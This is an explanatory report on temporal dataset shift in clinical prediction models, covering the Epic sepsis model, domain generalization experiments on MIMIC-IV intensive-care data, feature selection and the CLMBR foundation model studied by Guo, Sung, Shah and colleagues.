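# Nigam Shah's research on temporal dataset shift in clinical machine learning models

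## What is temporal dataset shift, and how does it affect clinical prediction models?

Temporal dataset shift is a difference that arises over time between the data developers used to train a model and the data the model later receives. It is a practical problem for clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death in hospital or an unusually long stay. These models usually use data from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments and measurements.

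A hypothetical hospital builds a model in 2013 to predict which patients will die before discharge. Its analysts collect the records of everyone admitted from 2009 to 2012. Training finds the weights that best connect each patient's features (age, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and drugs given on the first day) to the outcome, whether the patient died. The analysts test the model, are satisfied with the results, link it to the hospital's record system and don't update the weights afterward. In 2020, the hospital's doctors still get risk estimates for new patients based on how patients fared between 2009 and 2012.

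### What changes in a hospital

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) describes changes in health care at three levels: patients, clinical practice, and administration, which mostly means the record system. These changes can be abrupt or gradual, and some recur.

The mix of patients changes when the local population ages, other doctors start referring different cases, or a new disease appears. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, cite earlier work on US case data in which the age mix of Covid-19 patients changed throughout the pandemic, enough to confound estimates of how much mortality had improved.

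Clinical practice changes with new trials, guidelines, staff, drugs and tests, and with changes in what insurers pay for. Suppose that in 2010 the invented hospital's doctors ordered a blood lactate test only for patients who looked gravely ill, and that by 2018 they order it for anyone with a suspected infection. The model still gives the presence of the test in a record the same weight as when having the test, whatever the result, was a warning sign, even though the test is now routine.

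Record systems change when a hospital switches vendor, modifies its software or adopts a new set of codes. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston changed its EHR system in 2008, and Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, found that models predicting death there suddenly became less accurate at the same time. This can happen even if the patients haven't changed. When a measurement gets a new label, the model's weight for the old label applies to an empty column. Cancer registries have also changed their codes, over a longer period. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, traced models of lung cancer survival through several coding schemes for the extent of the disease. One scheme came into use in 1983, another had replaced it by 1988, and the second went out of use in 2003. Accuracy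 jumped when each scheme was introduced, but models that relied on a scheme could lose much of their accuracy once it was no longer used.

### Types of shift

Write *x* for a patient's features and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the probability of every combination of the two, for example of an 80-year-old with high lactate who dies. Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between training and use:

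$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, where the bar means "given":

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the outcome does not: $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x)$ while $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$. For example, if a nursing home opens near the hospital, many more 85-year-olds may arrive, but an 85-year-old with a given set of results is as likely to die as before. The shift does not harm the model's risk estimates if they were already correct for such patients, but often they were not, because the training data included too few of them.

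In **concept shift**, the relation between the inputs $x$ and the outcome $y$ changes, but the distribution of inputs does not: $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$ while $P_{\text{train}}(x) = P_{\text{use}}(x)$. For example, if a new treatment halves the death rate from pneumonia, the same kinds of patients still arrive with the same test results, but the model's old weights now overestimate the risk of death for those with pneumonia.

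In **prior probability shift**, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the distribution of features stays the same among patients with the outcome and among those without it: $P_{\text{train}}(y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y)$ while $P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{use}}(x \mid y)$. This assumption fits cases where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a fever and 20% of other patients do. When 10% of all patients have influenza, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. In an epidemic, when 20% have influenza, the chance rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. A model trained before the epidemic would therefore underestimate the risk for feverish patients.

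The influenza example also shows that these categories can overlap. $P(y \mid x)$ rose from 31% to 50% for feverish patients, and the share of patients with a fever rose from 26% to 32%, so one could just as well describe the epidemic as concept shift and covariate shift together. The choice of name depends on the assumed direction of causation. Guo and colleagues use covariate and concept shift for settings where the features cause the outcome, and prior probability shift for settings where the outcome causes the features. They add that covariate and concept shift can coexist. This must be common in hospitals, because a pandemic brings different patients, a different death rate and new treatments within months. Zhou and colleagues could not guarantee that any one of the textbook assumptions held in the real datasets they studied. None of the 15 studies in Guo and colleagues' review formally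 defined the shift to be corrected.

### Discrimination and calibration

A model can have poor discrimination, poor calibration, or both. **Discrimination** is how well the model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. **Calibration** is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. An example with four invented patients and two invented models shows the difference.

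| Patient | What happened | Risk from model 1 | Risk from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 40% | 50% |
| B | Died | 30% | 50% |
| C | Survived | 20% | 50% |
| D | Survived | 10% | 50% |

There are four ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and model 1 ranks all four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. But it is poorly calibrated, because its predicted risks add up to one expected death and two patients died. Model 2 gives all four patients a risk of 50%, and half of them died, so it is well calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. With real data, analysts use thousands of patients and compare predicted with observed rates across the whole range of risk.

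Dataset shift can worsen calibration without affecting discrimination, or the reverse. In the influenza epidemic, the model's calibration fails but its AUROC stays at 0.80, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among infected and among uninfected patients, and neither distribution has changed. Discrimination would worsen instead if the hospital began treating its mildest cases at home and sending its most severe to a regional centre. Each remaining patient's risk would be unchanged, so a model that estimated those risks accurately would stay calibrated. But the remaining patients would be more alike and therefore harder to rank, so the AUROC would fall.

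Which failure matters more depends on how the hospital uses the model. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, poor calibration will lead them to treat too many patients or too few. If a nurse has time to visit only the ten patients at highest risk, the model needs to rank patients correctly, but the nurse would still visit the same patients if every predicted risk were too low.

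### Why a random split hides decay

Developers normally test a model on patients held back from training, and they commonly pick these patients at random from the whole study period. If the invented hospital held back a random fifth of its patients from 2009 to 2020, the model would be tested on patients from 2020 after training on other patients from 2020. The training data would already include the new treatment, the new lactate policy and the new codes. A deployed model is used on patients who arrive after it was trained, so its training data can't include later changes like these. Developers can reproduce this situation by splitting the records by date, training on 2009 to 2012 and then testing on 2013, 2014 and each later year in turn.

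Few researchers account for time when they evaluate clinical models. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers in the proceedings of a 2022 conference on machine learning for health did so. One reason may be that the people who prepare medical data for public release often remove the dates to protect patients. Zhou, Chen and Lipton's method steps through a dataset one period at a time, trains a model on the data available by then, and tests it on every later period. When they applied it to logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, the accuracy from a random split was mostly higher than that of any model a hospital could have deployed by the date in question.

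A random split can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. Kenneth Jung and Nigam Shah showed this in 2015, in *Implications of non-stationarity on predictive modeling using EHRs*. They used four years of data from outpatient wound care centres, covering over 150,000 wounds in 59,958 patients, to predict from the first week of care which wounds would be slow to heal. They compared simple models with complex ones, including stacking, in which one model learns to combine the predictions of several others. Stacking did better than the best simple model when they split the data into training and test sets by patient, but this advantage disappeared when they split it by date. Conclusions about calibration also depended on the split.

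A likely explanation is that complex models pick up finer patterns, some of which hold only for the years in the training data. This was one task in one set of clinics, but Zhou and colleagues later saw something similar elsewhere. In predicting five-year survival in colon cancer, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.873 when the data were split at random, compared with 0.867 for logistic regression. When the data were split by date, the neural network did better only while the models were less than four years old, and then did worse. In national data on Covid-19 deaths, the advantage lasted less than seven months. But logistic regression was the best choice under either split in MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel, and in a smaller Covid-19 dataset from Pennsylvania the simple and complex models held up about equally well over time.

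Even splitting data by date can miss a decline in model performance if analysts look only at the average over all patients. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) tested 1,010 prediction tasks, built from 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020. They found shift across the whole population in 9.7% of the tasks and in at least one subgroup of patients in 93.0%. Insurance claims are less detailed than hospital records, so these percentages may not apply to models built on hospital records.

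### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example from a deployed model concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of EHR software, developed a sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015 and supplied it to hundreds of US hospitals. The model did worse than expected on data from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, cite it to show how badly shift can affect patient care and doctors' trust.

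In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, including 2,552 with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

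The period, the hospital and the definition of sepsis all changed between development and evaluation, so this gap can't be attributed to time alone. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official US criteria and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted, which alone makes the task harder. A later study, covered in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model's performance also varied across nine hospitals in one network.

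Epic released a second version in November 2022, and its results look much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems, with wide differences between institutions and a high alert burden. The new version uses a different algorithm and a different definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so these results do not isolate the effect of time either. To do that, researchers need to compare different years at the same hospital, using the same outcome definition.

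### The team and its papers

Lin Lawrence Guo, Lillian Sung, Nigam Shah and their colleagues set up their experiments this way. Guo and Sung worked at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where Sung also specialises in childhood cancer. Shah and several of the other authors worked in biomedical informatics at Stanford. Guo led three of the four papers, and Sung was senior author and Shah a co-author on all four. For the review, Guo and Sung gathered and analysed the data, and all the authors contributed to the design and interpretation. Shah's study of wounds with Jung came six years before the collaboration's first paper on temporal dataset shift.

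That first paper, from September 2021, was the systematic review of existing remedies. In February 2022, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. The team then used Stanford's own records for the March 2023 study by Guo and colleagues, which tested models pretrained on large numbers of patients. The code for that study is in the repository of Shah's laboratory. *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance* (Lemmon, Guo and colleagues, 2023), in a May 2023 journal issue, examined whether models with fewer input features maintain their performance better over time.

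## How much accuracy did intensive-care models lose, and did training for stability prevent it?

With most remedies for temporal dataset shift, a hospital updates a model after noticing that it has become less accurate. In their 2022 experiment, Guo and colleagues tested whether a different way of training could make a model stay accurate longer, without anyone knowing in advance what would change. They first measured how much accuracy ordinary models lost over a decade of intensive care in Boston. Then they tried algorithms designed to find patterns that stay the same from one setting to the next.

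### Patients and predictions

The team used MIMIC-IV, which then held intensive-care records for 53,150 patients. To protect privacy, the database's curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount and reveal only a three-year block in which the patient received care. This left the team with four blocks, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. They picked one stay at random for each adult and excluded stays shorter than four hours, which left 9,042 to 10,289 patients per block.

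Each model made its prediction four hours after admission to intensive care. Of the four outcomes predicted, only long stays became much more common over the decade.

| Outcome | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 7 days | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Long stay (over 3 more days in intensive care) | 29.8% | 28.4% | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| Invasive ventilation begun within 24 hours | 10.2% | 10.1% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
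| Sepsis within 7 days | 12.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

For ventilation and sepsis, the team excluded patients who already had the outcome at the time of prediction, so these two tasks had only 5,410 to 7,447 patients per block.

The features were demographics, earlier diagnoses and procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results and bedside measurements. The team turned nearly all of them into yes-or-no columns, such as whether a drug appears in the record or whether a test result falls in the top fifth. The models were neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can differ by chance, so the team trained 20 for each condition and averaged their performance.

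### What each model was compared with

The team used the 2008–2010 model to represent a hospital's practice of building a model once and never updating it. They tested it on each later block of years and compared it with a model trained on that block and tested on the same patients.

One might expect them to compare the old model's later accuracy with its own earlier accuracy. Ji, Alaa and Sontag explain in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* why this can mislead. Patients in one year may simply be easier to predict than patients in another. In their insurance data, a 2019 model that predicted who would have a colonoscopy had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, so it seemed to have improved. But a model trained on 2020 data did far better on the same 2020 patients. They therefore count a task as shifted only if

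$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new data}}(\text{new model}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{new data}}(\text{old model}) > 0$$

by a margin too large to be chance. When they used the simpler before-and-after comparison instead, it missed 61 of the 98 shifts they had found and raised 35 false alarms.

The 2008–2016 model, which had standard training on the first three blocks together, is the fair comparison for the special algorithms because they learned from the same years. The 2017–2019 model is a best case that no hospital could have had in time, because training it requires patient outcomes from the years it is meant to predict.

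### How the algorithms work

Let $R_e(\theta)$ be the average error, in period $e$, of a network with weights $\theta$. Standard training minimizes the average over all $n$ patients, of whom $n_e$ belong to period $e$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n} R_e(\theta)$$

The periods play no real part here, since the sum is the same however one divides up the patients.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error in whichever period the network handles worst:

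$$\min_\theta \max_e R_e(\theta)$$

During training, the algorithm gives more weight to periods with larger errors. If the errors in three periods are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, the third period gains weight until its error falls or another period has the largest error. The hope is that a model that performs acceptably in every past period will also do so in future ones.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) treats the network as two parts, a representation that summarizes the patient and a final classifier that turns the summary into a risk. It favours representations for which the same classifier is best in every period. Take the lactate test that doctors once ordered only for very sick patients and later ordered routinely. The best weight for "test ordered" is high in the early years and low in the later ones, so IRM should discourage the network from using that feature. In its usual form, the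 algorithm minimizes

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w R_e(w\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2 \right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term is the penalty. It measures how quickly the error in one period would change if one rescaled the output for that period alone. If it is zero everywhere, no period calls for a small rescaling of its own. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

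The other three algorithms match distributions. Each minimizes the average error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how much the periods differ inside the network:

- CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the means and covariances of the hidden-layer values, that is, their averages and how they vary together.
- MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares the whole distribution of predictions. It checks whether two predictions from the same period are more alike, on average, than two from different periods.
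- Adversarial learning adds a second, smaller network that tries to guess a patient's period from the representation. The main network learns to make this guess as hard as possible.

None of these three measures of difference uses the outcome, so they suit unsupervised domain adaptation, which can include patients whose outcomes are not yet known. For that experiment, the team pooled the patients from 2008–2016 and matched them with 100, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without using the later patients' outcomes. A hospital could do the same, since it has its newest patients' features before it learns their outcomes.

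### Results

Accuracy declined much more for some outcomes than for others, and most for sepsis and long stays. In predicting sepsis in 2017–2019, a model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101) than a model trained on 2017–2019 data. The team did not investigate why the declines differed between outcomes.

Adding newer data helped. On patients from 2017–2019, the 2008–2016 model's AUROC was up to 0.049 higher than the 2008–2010 model's. It was still up to 0.071 lower than the 2017–2019 model's, with some exceptions for death and ventilation. These two maximum differences may come from different tasks. Where shift was strong, the 2017–2019 model did better even though it learned from less than half as many patients as the 2008–2016 model. For long stays, it had about 7,000 patients, compared with roughly 20,400.

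The special algorithms did about as well as standard training on the same years. Some were significantly better than the 2008–2016 model and some significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. They report AUROC differences from −0.003 to 0.050 in the abstract, but don't state which task produced the upper figure or which model's score was subtracted from the other's, so 0.050 can't be assumed to be a gain. The number of unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference.

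### What this means for 100 patients

To put the sepsis result in clinical terms, the team imagined 100 patients entering intensive care in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and doctors who act when the predicted risk is above 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients who develop sepsis that the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients who don't develop sepsis that it doesn't flag.

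| Model | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial learning, with 1,500 unlabelled patients | 2017–2019 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 4 | 23 |

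The first row shows what doctors would expect from the model's original test. With a sensitivity of 0.65, the model misses 35% of the 11 cases, or about 4. With a specificity of 0.72, it wrongly flags 28% of the other 89 patients, or about 25. The second row shows what doctors would actually get. The model misses 43% of the cases, or about 5, and wrongly flags 36% of the other patients, or about 32. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 22% to 16%.

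Sensitivity and specificity both fell, which means the model had become worse at ranking patients. Poor calibration alone can't explain both drops. If every predicted risk had merely drifted upward, the model would have raised more false alarms but also caught more cases.

The 2008–2016 model misses one fewer case than the 2017–2019 model but raises six more false alarms. At a fixed threshold, a model that predicts higher risks overall will flag more patients with and without the outcome, so we can't tell from these counts which model ranks patients better. The counts also don't apply to a hospital that acts on, for example, the ten patients at highest risk rather than everyone above 10%. The row for adversarial learning is almost the same as the row for standard training on the same years.

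### Why matching can fail

One explanation needs only arithmetic. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no predictions of a long stay, and matching has worked perfectly, so that it flags the same share of patients, $q$, in both periods. Long stays made up 29.8% of the total in 2008–2016 and 35.2% in 2017–2019. In each period, the error rate is at least the gap between the share flagged and the share who stay long, because every patient in that gap is a mistake. So

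$$\text{error}_{\text{old}} + \text{error}_{\text{new}} \geq |q - 0.298| + |q - 0.352| \geq 0.054$$

If the model flags 29.8% of patients in both periods, it could classify every earlier patient correctly, but it must miss at least 5.4 of every 100 later patients. A model that can flag more patients in the later period would not have this problem.

Zhao and Gordon proved this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) for models that must flag two social groups at equal rates, and the algebra is the same for two periods. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), if the outcome rates differ, the minimum combined error rises as the feature distributions align better.

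But this can't fully explain the Boston results. The sepsis rate was about 11.2% in 2008–2016 and 10.6% in 2017–2019, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.6 percentage points for sepsis, the task with the worst decay, and close to zero for deaths.

Matching can also fail when outcome rates are equal, because it may line up the wrong patients. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example with a single feature in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In the old data, the feature is spread evenly from −1 to 0, and everyone above −0.5 has the outcome. In the new data, it is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and everyone below 1.5 has the outcome. Half the patients have the outcome in each period, and a rule that predicts the outcome for values between −0.5 and 1.5 is right for all of them.

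Adding 1 to every old value and subtracting 1 from every new one matches the two periods perfectly, since both sets of values then run evenly from 0 to 1. But the patients with the outcome now have values above 0.5 in the old period and below 0.5 in the new one. Any rule that is right about a value in one period is therefore wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%. This problem can't be detected from the unlabelled data, because the matched values have the same distribution in both periods.

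In the Boston experiment, the distribution of predicted risks shifted between periods as much under these algorithms as under standard training. The team chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out patients from 2014–2016, which tended to select small values that had little effect on training. These patients came from the same years as the training data, so testing on them could not show which values would make the models more stable in later years. But the team also tried larger values of $\lambda$, and performance did not improve.

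### Limits of the study and later evidence

The results come from one hospital, and three-year blocks are too coarse to show whether accuracy declined steadily or fell suddenly. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a newer release of the database that adds patients from 2020–2022 but still gives only three-year blocks, and a stay can fall in a year just outside its block.

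Guo and colleagues also had no data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, so their figures may understate how quickly a model can fail. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* found shift across the whole population in 98 tasks, 62 of which were in 2020.

Of the 36 shifts before 2020 in the insurance data, 32 concerned laboratory results. Some arose when many laboratories, between 2017 and 2018, adopted a new formula for estimating kidney function and recorded the result under a new code. A model trained to predict low values under the old code could be right about a patient's kidneys and still be scored as wrong. When Ji, Alaa and Sontag merged six such outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients. Knowing the cause led to a simple fix in this case, and the Boston team attributed its negative result to the difficulty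 of making models robust without knowing what type of shift to expect.

However, restricting models to features that cause the outcome does not always make them more accurate in new settings. The rationale for doing so is that a disease's effect on survival should be more stable than a hospital's habits in ordering tests. *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks, including death and length of stay in intensive care, and sepsis. Models with all the available features were more accurate than models with only causal ones, in both familiar and new settings, and their accuracy fell no further between the two. IRM, which grew out of the same causal reasoning, typically did no better than standard models restricted to causal features. The evidence on temporal shift is indirect, because the settings were not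 always periods of time (in a diabetes task they were ethnic groups). The causal models also had very few features to use in the intensive-care tasks, where only 6 of 7,492 met the strict definition of causal.

Other methods have done better. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tested anchor regression on data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. Anchor regression penalizes differences between environments in the average residual (the actual outcome minus the predicted one). Predictions can therefore rise when the outcome becomes more common, which strict matching forbids. The method improved accuracy mainly at the hospitals least like those in the training data. A single hospital probably changes less in three years than these hospitals differ from one another, so anchor regression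 could help less with changes over time.

In the 2023 paper *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, Wu, Yao and colleagues tested their method, SLDG, on MIMIC-IV by training on earlier patients and testing on those admitted after 2014. SLDG clusters patients separately by each type of feature, such as diagnoses or treatments, instead of using calendar periods to define environments. It trains a small classifier for each cluster, then predicts a new patient's risk from a weighted mix of the classifiers' predictions, with the nearest clusters counting most.

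| Method | AUROC, readmission within 15 days | AUROC, death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on earlier patients | 0.665 | 0.861 |
| IRM | 0.668 | 0.876 |
| Adversarial learning | 0.673 | 0.873 |
| SLDG | 0.690 | 0.899 |
| Training on the later patients | 0.693 | 0.898 |

IRM and adversarial learning again brought only modest gains. Wu and colleagues say that methods using broad time periods are weak because the periods are too coarse. SLDG performed almost as well as a model trained on the later patients, but its success depended on the details of the clustering. With k-means, a standard clustering method, its AUROC for readmission fell to 0.670, little better than standard training. The tasks also differ from the Boston team's, so it is unknown whether SLDG would have prevented the decline in sepsis prediction.

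*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026; this is Zijian Guo, not Lin Lawrence Guo) is the most direct attempt to slow decay over many years. Its method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one, then treats weighted mixtures of these models as guesses about the future. It discards mixtures that predict current patients badly and chooses the final model to keep error as low as possible under the worst of the remaining guesses.

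ADAPT resembles GroupDRO, except that it uses the current year to limit which bad cases count. That limit seems to matter. The researchers also tested maximin, an older worst-case method without the limit, on predicting suicide attempts within a year from the records of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. For patients in 2020, maximin models trained in earlier years had a mean AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.846 for ordinary models trained on all the data up to the same years and 0.881 for ADAPT.

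Xiong and colleagues measured ageing as the share of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.50) that a model loses with time. If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and an old one has 0.77 on the same patients, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%. ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, while models trained in the ordinary way on all past data lost 5.1% and 12.1%.

These figures can't be compared directly with the intensive-care results because the task was different and the researchers had yearly data, which MIMIC-IV doesn't provide. ADAPT also relies on future changes resembling mixtures of past ones, and its developers say that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would require additional strategies.

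## Did fewer input features or pretraining on more patients make models last longer?

In the Boston experiment, the team changed the training algorithm and kept the input features the same. In two papers published in 2023, they changed the inputs instead. In one, they cut the number of features, and in the other, they replaced the features with a summary produced by a neural network trained on many patients' records.

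### Fewer features

A model with thousands of inputs depends on thousands of details of care and record-keeping that can change. If a hospital stops using a code, a model that never used that code is unaffected. Lemmon and colleagues therefore tested whether models with fewer features lose less performance over time, using the same MIMIC-IV periods and the same four outcomes as the earlier experiment. Their baseline was a logistic regression with all the features, trained on data from 2008–2010. It was significantly worse at predicting long stays and sepsis for patients from 2017–2019. They compared it with models that used features chosen by L1 regularization, Remove and Retrain (ROAR) or causal feature selection.

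L1 regularization removes features during training. It adds a penalty to the average error $R(w)$ for the size of each weight $w_j$:

$$\min_w R(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The baseline used the L2 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$. Both penalties pull weights toward zero, but the L1 pull stays constant while the L2 pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so weights rarely reach zero under L2. Suppose a model has one feature and its error is $(w-a)^2/2$, so that $a$ is the best weight without a penalty, and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. If $a$ is 0.5, the weight becomes 0.40 under L1 and 0.42 under L2. If $a$ is 0.08, the weight becomes 0.07 under L2 but exactly zero under L1, which removes the feature from the model.

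ROAR ranks features by estimated importance, removes some, retrains the model without them and measures the change in accuracy. Retraining matters because features overlap. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, removing one from an already trained model makes its predictions worse, but a retrained model can rely on the other.

Causal feature selection usually looks for the direct causes of the outcome, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For sepsis, these might include a catheter (a cause), high lactate (an effect) and liver disease (another cause of high lactate). Liver disease is included because it helps explain a high lactate result in a patient without sepsis. In theory, once a model has this set, no other feature improves its predictions.

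L1 and ROAR kept only 3.7% to 12.6% of the features, and the resulting models performed about as well as the full model in both 2008–2010 and 2017–2019. Most of the features were therefore unnecessary, but removing them did not slow the decay. A likely reason is that both methods keep the features that predict best in the training years, and data from those years can't show which features will later become misleading.

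Lemmon and colleagues then kept the features chosen from 2008–2010 and estimated new weights for them on 2017–2019 data. These models generally performed as well as models trained on 2017–2019 data with every available feature. This suggests that the old models got worse mainly because their weights were outdated, not because they lacked newer features. A hospital could therefore retrain a much smaller model and have fewer columns to check whenever its record system changes.

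Causal selection generally kept even fewer features, with mixed results. A larger causal feature set maintained performance in the early years but improved calibration in later years only for long stays. This fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that causal features do not reliably help models in new settings.

### How CLMBR summarizes a patient

The other study used an EHR foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many patients' records without outcome labels and then reused for particular predictions. Stanford's model is CLMBR, short for clinical language model-based representations. Despite the name, it reads medical codes and not written notes. Guo and colleagues described how it works:

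1. The software arranges a patient's record as a sequence of days, each with its codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. It also adds broader parent codes. For example, the code for impacted earwax in both ears, H61.23, brings in H61.2 (impacted earwax) and H61 (other disorders of the external ear).
2. The network represents each code as a list of numbers and averages the lists for the day. It then adds the patient's age and the time since the previous day in the record.
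3. The network combines the days so far into a summary of 800 numbers.
4. It uses the summary to predict which codes will appear on the next day in the record. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on this task.

If $r_{i-1}$ is the summary after day $i-1$ and $e_c$ is the list of numbers for code $c$, the predicted probability is

$$P(\text{code } c \text{ on day } i) = \sigma(e_c \cdot r_{i-1})$$

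where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The next day's codes serve as the answers, so nobody needs to label the records.

After pretraining, the team froze the network's weights and fed the 800 numbers into a logistic regression for each outcome. The rationale is that a summary of how codes relate to one another may stay valid longer than the link between any one code and an outcome. For instance, if two drugs treat the same disease, the network may learn to produce similar summaries for patients on either drug, so a later switch from one drug to the other would affect predictions less.

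The baseline was also logistic regression, but its inputs were based on counts of codes. These inputs recorded which codes appeared in the past day, week, month and earlier, and which test results were abnormal.

### Results at Stanford

The team trained the task models on data from adults admitted to Stanford's hospital in 2009–2012 and tested them on patients admitted up to August 2021. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days. The count-based model clearly got worse at predicting long stays and transfers to intensive care.

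| Outcome | Later period | AUROC decay, CLMBR | AUROC decay, count-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Average over later years | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Intensive-care admission | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The team measured decay by subtraction, so 3.3% presumably means that the AUROC fell by 0.033. CLMBR decayed less on the first two outcomes but more on readmission. Guo and colleagues' headline figures are an average decay of 3% for CLMBR and 7% for the count-based model after five to nine years. These averages cover only tasks in which performance visibly deteriorated, which excludes readmission.

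These are before-and-after comparisons, so they have the weakness that Ji, Alaa and Sontag identified. But both models were tested on the same patients, so a change in how hard patients' outcomes are to predict should affect both, though perhaps not equally.

The team also trained networks with the same design as CLMBR directly on each outcome, without pretraining. CLMBR did at least as well as these networks in every comparison except calibration for long stays and deaths in 2017–2021, so its advantage over the count-based model did not come only from using a neural network. Calibration was also mixed in the comparison with the count-based model, so CLMBR could rank a hospital's patients better but predict their risks less accurately. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing the model, might correct this.

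### Higher accuracy and slower decay

One model can outperform another in later years even if its performance declines just as fast or faster. Suppose model A's AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.82 while model B's falls from 0.78 to 0.77. Model A lost more but still ranks the later patients better. Guo and colleagues reported both AUROC and its decline because clinicians probably care more about how well a model works now, while those who approved it may care whether it still performs as promised. CLMBR had the higher AUROC in both early and later years for every outcome except readmission, but its advantage in decay was more modest.

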